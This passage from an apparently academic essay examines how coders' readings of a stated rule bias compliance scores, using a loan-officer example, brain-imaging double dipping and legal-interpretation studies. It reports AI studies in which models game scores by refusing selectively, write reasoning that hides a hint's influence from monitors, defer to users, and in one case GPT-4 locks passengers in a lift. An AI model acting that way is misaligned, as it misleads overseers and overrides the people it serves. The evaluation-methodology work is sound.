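The people or models being tested can also affect which cases drop out. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measure how far language models comply with obligations taken from published documents such as financial regulations and AI companies' own specifications. Their main score excludes requests that a model declines, so, as they point out, a model can raise its score by refusing selectively, without meeting any obligation. Another exclusion lowers the scores. They withheld 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models keep rules of that kind most reliably.

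Answers such as "it depends" raise the same problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. They ranked 16 values by each method and correlated the two rankings. Allowing the models to answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and excluding those answers, raised the correlation for one Llama model from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered the same options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. Scoring alone does not explain these changes, because the models answered afresh each time with different options.

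If different cases drop out for different models, an experimenter can rescore all the models on the cases they have in common. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to a user's opinions, discards a response when its judges disagree about it or find it uninformative. As a check, it rescores eight models on only the prompts that survived for all of them, about half the total. One ranking stayed the same, and the other changed only among three models that were statistically tied. This check makes the comparison between models fair, but it cannot show how any of them would have scored on the discarded half.

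### One set of reasoning traces, three scores

Some of the best evidence on how much a scoring standard matters comes from work on a related question, whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers (procedures for sorting texts into categories) to the same 10,276 reasoning traces.

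*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study, explains where the traces came from. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints included a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer ("sycophancy"), a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation ("consistency"), a tag in the question's metadata, a statement that the automatic grader expected the answer, and a claim that someone had got it from the answer key without permission ("unethical"). Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and counted a trace as faithful if it acknowledged the hint.

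The first classifier searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of traces. The second, the "pipeline", ran the same search and passed any trace without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found an acknowledgement in 82.6 percent of traces. The third used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge every trace, and found one in 69.7 percent. The figure for the word search is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82 percent. The other two figures agree with both of his breakdowns, and they differ by 12.9 percentage points.

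| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Acknowledged according to the pipeline only | Acknowledged according to Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

The gap between the classifiers is 43.4 points for hints from a professor and only 2.9 for hints about the grader. They disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 grader traces, almost one in five, but those disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. For the professor hints, 883 of the 885 disagreements went the same way.

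Young explains the gap with an example in which a model writes that the professor suggested answer B, and that after analysing the chemical properties it also arrives at B. The word search counts this trace as faithful because the professor is mentioned. Sonnet treats the chemistry as the model's real reason and the professor's suggestion as incidental, so it counts the trace as unfaithful. The word search applies a standard of *mention*, which only requires the hint to appear in the reasoning. Sonnet applies a standard of *dependence*, which requires the reasoning to present the hint as a reason for the answer.

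Young considers both standards defensible, but they suit different purposes. In all these traces, the model had given another answer before it saw the hint, so if a trace mentions the professor but then presents B as reached independently, that explanation of the model's choice is probably wrong. Dependence is therefore the better standard for testing whether models can identify what influenced their answers. Mention is enough for someone monitoring traces who only wants to be alerted that there was a hint.

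However, mention became the pipeline's standard because of the order of the steps, and nobody seems to have chosen it. According to the companion study, the pipeline's three judges were told, like Sonnet, to look for dependence. But they only saw traces in which the search had found nothing, and for the professor hints the search alone had already caught 96.8 percent.

The stricter standard is more lenient for at least one type of hint. Given a metadata hint, a model might write that answer D seems "most consistent with the expected format". The word search finds no reference to the hint there, but Sonnet classifies the phrase as an indirect one. Sonnet's rate for this type of hint was 9.5 points higher than the pipeline's.

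The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Qwen's fall probably has a lot to do with the sycophancy hints, since under Sonnet's classification it acknowledged only 24 percent of them, compared with 96 percent of grader hints. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, although with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be between 0.16 and 0.90. The top and bottom were more stable, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in the first two places both times and Seed-1.6-Flash last.

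The choice of text to classify can affect the score more than the strictness of the classifier. Young also ran a simple keyword search on the models' reasoning and final answers separately, and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

The choice of cases also affects these results. Each model's score covers only the hints that changed its answer, so the models were scored on different mixes of hints. Young also left out a sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and accounted for 186 switched answers. The pipeline could not have detected an acknowledgement in any of those answers, and including them would have lowered its overall rate from 82.6 to 81.1 percent.

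The study has no labels from human readers, so it cannot show which classifier comes closest to what a careful person would conclude. It also tests whether reasoning acknowledges a hint, not whether behaviour follows a stated rule, so the 12.9 points do not estimate the gap between a literal and a charitable reading. The study still shows that two reasonable standards, applied to the same texts, can produce scores that differ by 3 points on one kind of case and 43 on another.

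### When the choice matters little

The formula for the difference between two readings implies that the choice of reading can hardly change the score when d is small, that is, when the readings disagree on few cases. A precise rule keeps d small, and so do cases that lie far from any boundary. If the officer's stack had contained only people with clean records and people with three or more late payments, both definitions of a history would have given the same predictions. In the colour experiment by Nemitz and colleagues, a drawing that is 90 percent red is above a threshold of 50 percent whether one counts pixels or judges by eye.

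Vague rules lead judges to disagree. One of the rules that He and colleagues gave to five judge models was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and at least one judge dissented in more than 85 percent of the conversations they tested.

Even when the rules are detailed, the choice of standard can change the score in difficult cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification for their behaviour. Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and much of the disagreement arose because they interpreted the specification differently. Among requests on which the five models had given very different answers, all five failed to comply in 9.7 percent of cases by majority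 vote, and in 49.4 percent if one judge's objection was enough. *SpecEval* (2025), which also scores models against their developers' specifications, found a smaller effect, with the strictest and most lenient judges differing by a little over 0.09 at most.

In some studies, the choice of correct response matters more than how generously the coder matches behaviour to it. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compared two annotators in six languages, using two sets of reference answers and both strict and relaxed matching. In Hindi, under strict matching, one annotator led by 4.0 points with the first set and trailed by 1.3 with the second. Relaxing the matching did not change the verdict in any language.

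If an experimenter tested only clear cases, the score would be the same under almost any reading, but it would be poor evidence of whether the officer knows her own habits. Nearly every lender turns down people who missed six loan payments this spring, so she could match the rule on all of them without knowing how she decides. The cases that would test this knowledge are often the ones on which readings differ.

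### When it reverses a ranking

Suppose a colleague decides on the same 20 applications and states her rule as "I turn down anyone with two or more late payments and approve everyone else." Her decisions match it in 17 cases, or 85 percent. Neither of the two doubts about the first officer's rule applies to hers, so her score is 85 percent however a coder settles them. The first officer scores lower than her colleague on the readings that give 58 or 70 percent and higher on those that give 90 or 100 percent, so which of them seems to know herself better depends entirely on how the coder reads the vaguer rule.

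Vagueness makes both higher and lower scores possible, so it does not in itself favour the first officer. It becomes an advantage when coders give speakers the benefit of the doubt or drop whatever is unclear. This is a reason to be wary of comparing models whose rules differ in precision, as the rules did in Mittal's audit.

Changing the scoring rule can change how models rank. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, put 406 questions about Indian financial regulation to 12 models and scored the same answers in two ways. In strict scoring, a program compared each answer with the wording and numbers of a reference answer. In the other method, a judge model graded whether the substance was right, except on yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth under strict scoring to first under the other method. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which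 is indistinguishable from zero with only 12 models. The scores measure whether answers were correct, not whether models followed a stated rule, and the judge was a small model that makes mistakes.

Pall also tried counting an answer as correct if either method accepted it. One DeepSeek model, which was last under strict scoring and tied for seventh under the judge, then tied for first. The combined method can accept an answer that the program rejected but can never reject one that the program accepted. The same is true of a coder who rechecks only the mismatches. If the loan officer gets credit whenever either definition of a history agrees with her decision, and the rule implies approval for everyone else, she scores 19 out of 20, or 95 percent, which is more than she gets when either definition is applied consistently.

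Rankings can also stay the same when scores change a lot. Rhodes and Singer rescored their stored responses with two more judge models from other companies. One model's score varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge, but the order of the models stayed the same. The models' scores were far apart, ranging from 0.55 to 0.88, and a judge that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. Pall's models were within 15 points of one another under strict scoring, and switching to the judge raised Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 19 points but Gemma 3 4B by only about 8.

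## How a coder who has seen the behaviour fits the rule to it

The loan officer's 20 decisions scored 58, 70, 90 or 100 percent depending on how a coder read her rule. A coder who has the decisions at hand while reading the rule can see which interpretation favours the officer in each case. *Contamination* is the influence of the observed behaviour on how a coder interprets the rule, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. The coder comes to a decision that seems to break the rule and wonders whether they have misunderstood it. They look for a reading of the rule that the decision complies with, find one because the rule is vague, and record a match.

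A coder who has seen the behaviour rereads the rule only when the decision conflicts with their first reading of it. Rereading is sensible then, since the coder may well have misread the rule, but hardly anyone rereads it after a match to check whether it might have required the opposite.

### From 18 matches to 20

The charitable reading did not explain why the officer had turned down one applicant with a single late payment and another who had never paid late. Suppose the coder opens the two applicants' files.

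The single payment was eleven weeks late. The coder reasons that one very long delay is as worrying as several short ones, and decides that any payment more than two months late counts as a history by itself. But another applicant's only late payment was nine weeks late, and the officer approved him, so the coder raises the limit to ten weeks. The applicant with the clean record had taken out her first loan four months earlier, while everyone else in the stack had been borrowing for at least six months. The coder decides that four months is too short to show whether someone pays on time, and that the rule, sensibly understood, requires the officer to turn down anyone who has been borrowing for less than six months.

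| Reading | Matches |
|---|---|
| Turn down for repeated late payments, approve everyone else | 18 of 20 |
| Also turn down for one payment more than ten weeks late | 19 of 20 |
| Also turn down anyone with less than six months of borrowing | 20 of 20 |

The last row is a *fitted reading*, one that a coder chooses, knowingly or not, because it makes the rule match behaviour already seen. The officer mentioned neither exception, and the coder would hardly have chosen ten weeks without knowing about the applicants at nine and eleven. Both exceptions are still plausible, since lenders do worry about long delays and short records, and someone who saw only the finished reading might think the coder had been careful.

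The two refusals may also have been the most informative of the officer's decisions. If both applicants were under 25, for example, the officer may be stricter with young people without realising it. An experimenter might look into that if the refusals were scored as mismatches, but would have no reason to if the score were perfect.

### The usual moves

The coder shifted a threshold to account for the long delay and added an exception for new borrowers. Narrowing the rule's scope can fit it to the behaviour just as well, as when the reader decided that the officer meant only instalment loans.

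A coder can also change the sense of a word. He and colleagues describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. After a passenger told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple asked to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe, then later let them out because keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. Locking them in followed the law if "harm" means infection but broke it if "harm" means confinement, and the reverse is true of releasing them. A coder who has read the whole dialogue can apply the first sense to the locking in and the second to the release, and record that both actions followed the law.

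If no reading of the rule fits the behaviour, the coder can decide that the rule does not apply and exclude the case. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) lists the statistical equivalent, removing outliers by a criterion chosen after the fact, among the common forms of circular analysis.

*Proofs and Refutations* (1963), by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is a classroom dialogue about people who defend a claim in this way. The class believes that in every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A pupil points out that a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that a polyhedron is really a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. When shown two pyramids joined along an edge, which give 3, Delta adds a condition about how faces may meet. After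 several rounds, a classmate complains that the old concept seems to have as many hidden clauses as there are counterexamples. He suggests ending the argument for good by calling something a polyhedron only if the formula holds for it. The loan officer would be doing the same if she defined "a history of late payments" as whatever record leads her to turn someone down.

### Why the fitted score is not evidence

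The score is meant to test whether the officer's decisions agree with her rule, so a low score must be possible. Under the fitted reading she scored 20 out of 20. If she had instead approved the two applicants covered by the exceptions, the coder would not have needed the exceptions, and the officer would still have scored 20 out of 20.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If the officer tossed a coin for each applicant, the chance that she would match a reading fixed in advance in all 20 cases is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so a perfect score would be strong evidence against coin-tossing. But a coder who can add unlimited exceptions will give a coin-tosser a perfect score every time, so a perfect score from that coder is no evidence against coin-tossing.

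Philosophers of science have argued about whether this reasoning is sound in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Ronald Giere's argument that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis" and so cannot support it. Colin Howson objected that a hypothesis with fixed content either conflicts with a fact or does not, however anyone arrived at it. In his example, someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses the share of black ones to estimate the share in the urn. The draws support the estimate very well, even though it comes entirely from them.

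Howson is right about the urn, but the corresponding claim about the officer is that the fitted reading describes how she decides. Her decisions support that claim to some extent, though each exception rests on a single applicant. These exceptions are ad hoc in Karl Popper's sense, because the coder introduced each one to explain a particular difficulty and none can be tested independently, at least within this stack. But the experimenter wanted to know whether the officer can describe her own practice, and her decisions cannot show that she can if the coder used them to write part of the description. The same answer applies to anyone who cites Davidson's point that behaviour is evidence of meaning.

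In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the last toss, because only that person seems to have a way of predicting the tosses. Likewise, a rule that correctly predicted 20 decisions would be a good guide to the officer's next one, but a rule adjusted to fit those decisions may not be.

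### How much the best of several readings gains

Most coders would be embarrassed to add an exception for every mismatch. Suppose a more restrained coder considers only five readings, adds nothing to them, and reports whichever best matches the behaviour. Suppose also that there are 10 cases with two possible responses each, that the behaviour is unrelated to the rule, and that each reading's predictions are set by independent coin tosses.

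The number of matches for any one reading, X, then follows a binomial distribution, with an average of 5:

$$P(X \le k) = F(k) = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{10}{j}$$

The best of five readings has at most k matches only if all five do, which has probability F(k)⁵. The average of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it reaches 1, 2, 3 and so on, so

$$E[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(1 - F(k-1)^5\right) \approx 6.8$$

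The score of 68 percent here comes entirely from the choice of reading, although it looks like modest self-knowledge. High scores also become much more common.

| Matches out of 10 | One reading fixed in advance | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 38% | 91% |
| 7 or more | 17% | 61% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 25% |
| 9 or more | 1% | 5% |

Real readings of the same rule overlap, so the gain is smaller. Suppose the five readings differ only in whether a history requires at least one, two, three, four or five late payments. Four applicants have one, two, three and four late payments respectively, and the readings all agree about the other six. Raising the threshold by one changes the prediction for a single applicant, so if the officer decides each case by tossing a coin, each change is equally likely to gain or lose a match. The first reading averages five matches, and the best of the five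 averages 19/16 more, or about 6.2.

Using more cases also helps. With 100 cases, the best of five unrelated readings matches about 56 percent of them on average. Having more readings makes the problem worse. The loan rule had 36 readings by the earlier count, and if they were unrelated, the best of them would match 8.2 of 10 cases on average. They overlap a great deal, so 8.2 is much too high for them, but a coder who invents exceptions as the need arises is not limited to 36.

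### The same mistake in brain research

Neuroscientists use the term *circular analysis*, or double dipping, for choosing what to analyse by looking at the data and then using the same data to test it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how large the effect can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They tried to tell from activity in one part of the brain which kind of object a person was looking at and which judgement they were making.

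The researchers first picked out the *voxels*, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain, whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. It was right more than 90 percent of the time about both the object and the judgement, when guessing would give 50 percent. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Splitting the data had not prevented this, because they had also used the test half to choose the voxels. Once they chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding had been entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the object fell to about 75 percent, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

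A study of stated rules could make the same mistake if one coder chose the reading after seeing all the decisions and a second, who knew nothing about the officer, then did the scoring. The second coder's independence would be worth little, because the first had already used the decisions to choose the reading. The figure of 90 percent would not apply, however, because a scan has something like 100,000 voxels to choose from, while a coder rarely has more than a few dozen plausible readings.

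Circularity can distort a result even when the selection is broadly correct. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B, and located it by looking for voxels more active in A than in a resting-like condition. This method found the region, but it included some voxels at the edge only because noise happened to favour A. The region then tested as more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, when the false alarm rate should have been 5 percent. A coder may similarly be right about the core of the officer's rule and still overstate her score by fitting the rule to her behaviour in borderline cases.

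Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong, since the circular part was sometimes inessential and the distortion may often have been small.

### A coder who tried only one reading

A coder might protest that they never compared readings and simply read the rule in the way that made sense. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answer the same protest from researchers who ran only one statistical test. With b for the behaviour, their distinctions translate into three ways of scoring a rule:

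$$\text{score}(R, b) \qquad \text{score}(R(b), b) \qquad \max_j\ \text{score}(R_j, b)$$

A coder may fix the reading R in advance, or try several readings and report the best. Between these two cases, a coder uses only one reading but would have used another if the behaviour had been different. Gelman and Loken think that researchers are usually in this middle position. When critics accuse researchers in this position of trying everything, the researchers truthfully deny it and conclude that their results are sound.

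One of Gelman and Loken's examples concerns the meaning of words. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy's theory was about "red and shades of red", so a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fit it. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another team, studying how women vote, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Either choice is defensible, but Gelman and Loken object that each choice can feel like the only natural one to someone who has seen a single set of data. They do not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

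That feeling makes it hard for coders to notice their own contamination. The coder who settled on ten weeks may sincerely believe they would have chosen that limit anyway, and they may be right, but nobody can check afterwards. Memory of the order of events doesn't help much either. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes researchers who go back and forth between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. A coder who revises a reading while working through a long list of cases could easily lose track in the same way.

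### When the coder expects violations

Contamination can also lower a score. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, circular analysis tends to push results towards the selection criterion, which is often the hypothesis being tested. A coder whose hypothesis is that people do not know their own minds will be looking for violations, and may choose the strict reading of the rule that produces them.

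In the loan officer example, such a coder would notice the five people she approved despite a late payment, and could pick the reading that gives her 58 percent. In the calculation with five unrelated readings and 10 cases, a coder who always reported the worst reading would find 3.2 matches on average, which is as far below 5 as the average for the best reading is above it.

Hostile contamination is probably harder to spot than the friendly kind, because a strict reading looks rigorous. A literal reading is hostile only if the coder would have read the rule more generously when doing so produced more violations.

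When a study compares two speakers, friendly contamination for one and hostile contamination for the other skew the comparison in the same direction. Two officers with the same rule and the same decisions could score 100 and 58 percent if the coder liked the first and distrusted the second. A company that tests its own model against a competitor's has a motive to make both mistakes.

### Charity without contamination

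A coder can read a rule charitably without being contaminated if she declares the reading and applies it to all cases alike, including those where it hurts the speaker. This is *open charity*. Suppose a coder had decided before seeing any decisions that a single payment more than two months late counts as a history. The officer's rejection of the applicant who was eleven weeks late would then have fit the rule, but her approval of the one who was nine weeks late would have broken it, so the score would have stayed at 18.

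If the coder had happened to declare a limit of ten weeks in advance, the officer would have earned her 19 matches fairly. Whether a reading is contaminated therefore depends on how the coder arrived at it, and can't be judged from its wording. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make a similar distinction for brain regions. A researcher can bias the results by choosing a region based on its activity in the same data, but not by choosing it purely by its anatomy.

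If a coder adds an exception after seeing the decisions, declaring it is better than hiding it because readers can then discount the score, but the score is still not a test. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil finds a flaw in the teacher's proof. The teacher could save face by claiming that he had meant something narrower all along, but he says that honesty forbids it and offers the narrower version as a replacement. A coder can likewise present the ten-week limit as a new hypothesis about how the officer decides, which can be tested only on decisions the coder has not yet seen.

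## Evidence that knowing the behaviour changes human judgement

The coder who settled on ten weeks is imaginary. To measure how often real coders do the same, an experimenter could give two groups the same stated rule and cases, show the decisions to only one group, and compare the readings. In the closest existing experiments, people judge whether somebody broke a rule, or what a law means when they already want one side to win. Researchers have also tested people who score behaviour under different expectations or who know how a story ended. None of these is quite the experiment described, so the size of the effect on coders of stated rules has to be inferred from similar tasks.

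### People who deny that a rule was broken

In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw (2015) gave 150 Americans one of five similar stories and asked whether the main character had broken the rules. In one story, Doreen wants to obey the speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Her speedometer shows 55, but it is faulty and she is doing 60. Only 56 percent of participants said the character had broken the rules, and those who disagreed were about as confident as the rest. They had probably understood the facts. In a companion experiment, Turri and Blouw kept only the 153 participants who had correctly answered questions such as how fast Doreen was driving and what the limit was. Only half of them agreed that it was in any sense incorrect for her to drive at that speed.

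Turri and Blouw think people say no because "she broke the rules" sounds like an accusation, and 92 percent of the 153 participants had said the character did not deserve criticism. When another 58 people could choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91 percent chose the first. In a further experiment, 71 participants answered both questions about a ship's technician who sent the wrong signal because of a misprint in his manual. The most common pair of answers, given by 41 percent, was that he had not broken the rules and that he had broken them unintentionally. Participants were about equally likely to say he had broken the rules whether the wrong signal started a war or only meant head office had to update a database.

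The details of the excuse seem to matter a lot. Turri and Blouw told 95 people about a chess player who took 45 seconds over a move when the limit was 30. Some also learned that he believed the limit was 60 seconds, or that someone had tricked him into believing it. Only two of the 95 denied that he had broken the rules. In the original chess story, participants learned exactly how the player came to be mistaken, and most denied that his move was incorrect in any sense. A coder who opens an applicant's file to see why the loan officer departed from her rule will find details of this kind.

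In *Excuse Validation: A Cross-cultural Study*, Turri repeated the experiment with 329 Koreans and Americans. Forty-seven percent said that the character had broken the rule, and the two countries did not differ reliably. Only 69 percent agreed with the milder statement that the character had broken it unintentionally, so milder wording helps less than the first experiments suggested. Older participants were more likely to say that nobody had broken a rule. Turri had not expected this result and wants to see it replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

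A speed limit leaves almost nothing to interpret, so these results show that people's verdicts can depart even from very clear wording. A phrase like "a history of late payments" is much more open to interpretation. But every participant knew what the character had done, so the experiments measure the effect of an excuse, not of seeing the behaviour. Doreen's excuse would also be rare in a test of a stated rule, because the loan officer and the coder normally see the same application. The reluctance to accuse probably depends on the question. A coder asked whether the officer broke her own rule may feel that the answer reflects on the officer's honesty, whereas saying what the rule requires for an applicant does not accuse anyone.

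### Readers who want one side to win

In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) surveyed more than 1,500 law students about several legal cases. In one, a man had offered an undercover police officer a gun in exchange for cocaine. American law lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether trading a gun counts as using it. The students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. They were also asked to set that preference aside and say which side's reading of the statute was better.

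Different students answered different versions of the question about the statute. The table compares students who strongly wanted the government to win with those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. It uses the regression for four cases combined, with readings on a scale from 1 (the defendant's) to 4 (the government's).

| Question about the statute | Difference in reading |
|---|---|
| Which reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the text? | 1.6 points |
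| Which reading better fits what the drafters intended? | 1.4 points |
| Which reading would ordinary readers think fits the text better? | 0.6 points |

The contrast was greatest in a case about a man who sold pornographic videos and said he did not know that a performer was a minor. The parties disputed whether "knowingly" in the statute applied to the performer's age. When students gave their own view of the ordinary meaning, between 16 and 89 percent chose the defendant's reading, depending on which side they wanted to win. The range was only 57 to 63 percent when they said what ordinary readers would think.

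Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people idealise legislators and project their own good sense onto them, but imagine ordinary readers as slightly duller than themselves. Whether or not this explanation is right, the result gives a practical reason to prefer the standard that came out of Kripke's discussion of rules, on which the officer's words require what competent speakers would say they require. A coder with a stake in the score is likely to judge what competent speakers would say more neutrally than what the words mean to the coder or what the officer must have intended.

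This evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned the students their preferences. A student may want the defendant to win because the defendant's reading seems more natural to them. The order of the questions made no difference to the answers, but that does not rule out this possibility.

In an earlier survey, reported in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) asked nearly 1,000 law students whether a statute was ambiguous. Students with strong policy preferences were much less likely than other students to say it was when asked for their own opinion. The link with preferences largely disappeared when students judged whether ordinary readers would find the statute ambiguous. This matters for coverage because a coder who strongly hopes for a result may keep doubtful cases that a neutral coder would drop, and feel sure of what the rule requires in them.

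*Reducing Sympathy Bias* (Katz, 2026) avoided the problem with correlations by randomly varying how likeable the person in each case was. In one of its four cases, an airline owed passengers compensation if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some participants read about a passenger who rarely complained and was seriously inconvenienced by the crew's negligence. Others read about a habitual complainer who was barely inconvenienced by bad weather. In another case, participants had to decide whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors, either for hikers or for drug smugglers, was "littering". The law gave no reason to treat the two versions of either case differently.

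Katz also told participants how to interpret the law. Among 262 Americans, those told to consider what the legislature intended sided with the likeable person 21.7 percentage points more often than with the unlikeable one. The gap was 26.4 points for those told to consider what would be reasonable policy, and effectively zero (−1.5 points) for those told to focus on the plain meaning of the text. Katz found a similar pattern among 339 legal practitioners, although they showed a bias in only two of the four cases. The bias appeared even when their written reasons did not mention the details that made the person likeable, so one could not tell from a coder's written justification whether sympathy had influenced the reading.

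The gap for intentions is a reason for caution about charitable readings, which also depend on guesses about what an author would have wanted. Katz's participants had to guess with no evidence beyond the law itself, much like a coder who has one sentence from a loan officer. A literal reading may therefore be safer when coders cannot avoid knowing who the speaker is. Katz also measured how clear and predictable each method of interpretation was, and neither clarity nor predictability explained the difference between the methods.

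Katz's result is hard to reconcile with the surveys by Farnsworth and colleagues, in which judgements of ordinary meaning followed preferences at least as closely as judgements of intention did. This may be partly because Katz's participants had to pass a test on their assigned method before starting. They were also reacting to a stranger's circumstances, which may be easier to put aside than a view about criminal justice. Evidence from real courts supports the Farnsworth finding. Katz cites an analysis of 632 Supreme Court decisions on workplace law, in which liberal justices used maxims about language to support liberal outcomes and conservative justices used them to support conservative ones. Telling coders to read literally is probably worthwhile, but it would be unwise to assume that it makes them neutral.

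People can also adjust the meaning of a word to fit conduct they know about. Katz reports that Sood and Darley (2012) told participants that an act of public nudity was punishable only if it caused harm. Participants found more harm in it when the nudist was promoting a political view opposed to their own. A coder would be doing something close to this by giving "harm" different senses for the two things GPT-4 did to the couple in the lift, though the motive would be a wish to make the behaviour fit rather than political disagreement.

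### The same footage under different descriptions

A coder may also have to classify the behaviour itself, as Mittal's program did with prose replies. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) studied how expectations affect this step. Participants played jurors in a case that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up a demonstration, and watched a video of it. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building. Half the participants believed the video showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed it showed a protest outside a campus recruitment centre against the military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from serving.

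The table gives the share of viewers who saw the protesters blocking people's way. "Hierarchical individualists" favour established authority and individual responsibility, and "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility.

| Viewers | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |

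Each group saw more blocking when it disagreed with the cause, by 21 points. Because the two differences ran in opposite directions, the simple average of the two groups is 59 percent under either description. An experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that the description had no effect. The same could happen with a panel of coders if some hope a model will keep its rule and others hope it will break it. Their average score might look unbiased even if their individual scores were badly distorted.

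The video experiment varied the political cause and held the legal question constant, so it provides little evidence of how a coder would interpret a rule. It also depended on strong political loyalties, and few people feel strongly about loan officers. A tick in a box marked "approve" is also much less open to biased interpretation than a crowded video.

Observers can show a similar bias without a political motive. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Frank Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) trained students in a scoring method and had them score the same footage of farm animals twice, with different background information each time. The students gave cattle higher panting scores when they believed the weather was hotter. They also saw relatively more friendly behaviour among pigs supposedly bred to be sociable, and rated hens more favourably when they believed the hens came from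 an organic farm.

These students had learned a scoring scheme and had no obvious interest in the results, so they were more like ordinary research coders than Kahan's viewers were. But they were judging continuous behaviour, with no sharp line between one act and another. The study gives stronger support for hiding expectations from coders who classify prose or video than for any estimate of how far those coders would reinterpret a rule.

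### Whether professionals do better

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and the evidence on whether judges are harder to influence is mixed. Katz describes an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), who asked judges whether an immigrant who pasted a false visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some judges read that he was paying for his daughter's liver transplant, and others that a drug cartel had hired him to find a thief. His purpose was legally irrelevant but affected the judges' answers. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had judges decide a case based on a real appeal to an international tribunal. Legally irrelevant features of the defendant changed how often judges upheld the decision, by up to 45 percent, while the precedent they received had no such effect. The judges cited only law and policy in their written reasons.

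Other studies found no bias among judges. Kahan and others (2016), which Katz also reviews, found that members of the public and law students interpreted ambiguous rules in favour of people who shared their politics, but that lawyers and judges did not. Klerman and Spamann (2022) found that irrelevant sympathies did not affect how 61 federal judges decided an ordinary car accident case. The comparison in *Traditional and Computational Canons* between courts and thousands of other readers also counts against the most cynical view of judges, that they cite rules of language only to justify outcomes they preferred. If that were true, we would expect the courts' interpretations to match those of most readers less often than they did.

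Legal training may sometimes protect people from some biases. Judges have years of practice at setting irrelevant facts aside and expect other lawyers to criticise their reasoning. A research assistant who codes stated rules usually has neither advantage.

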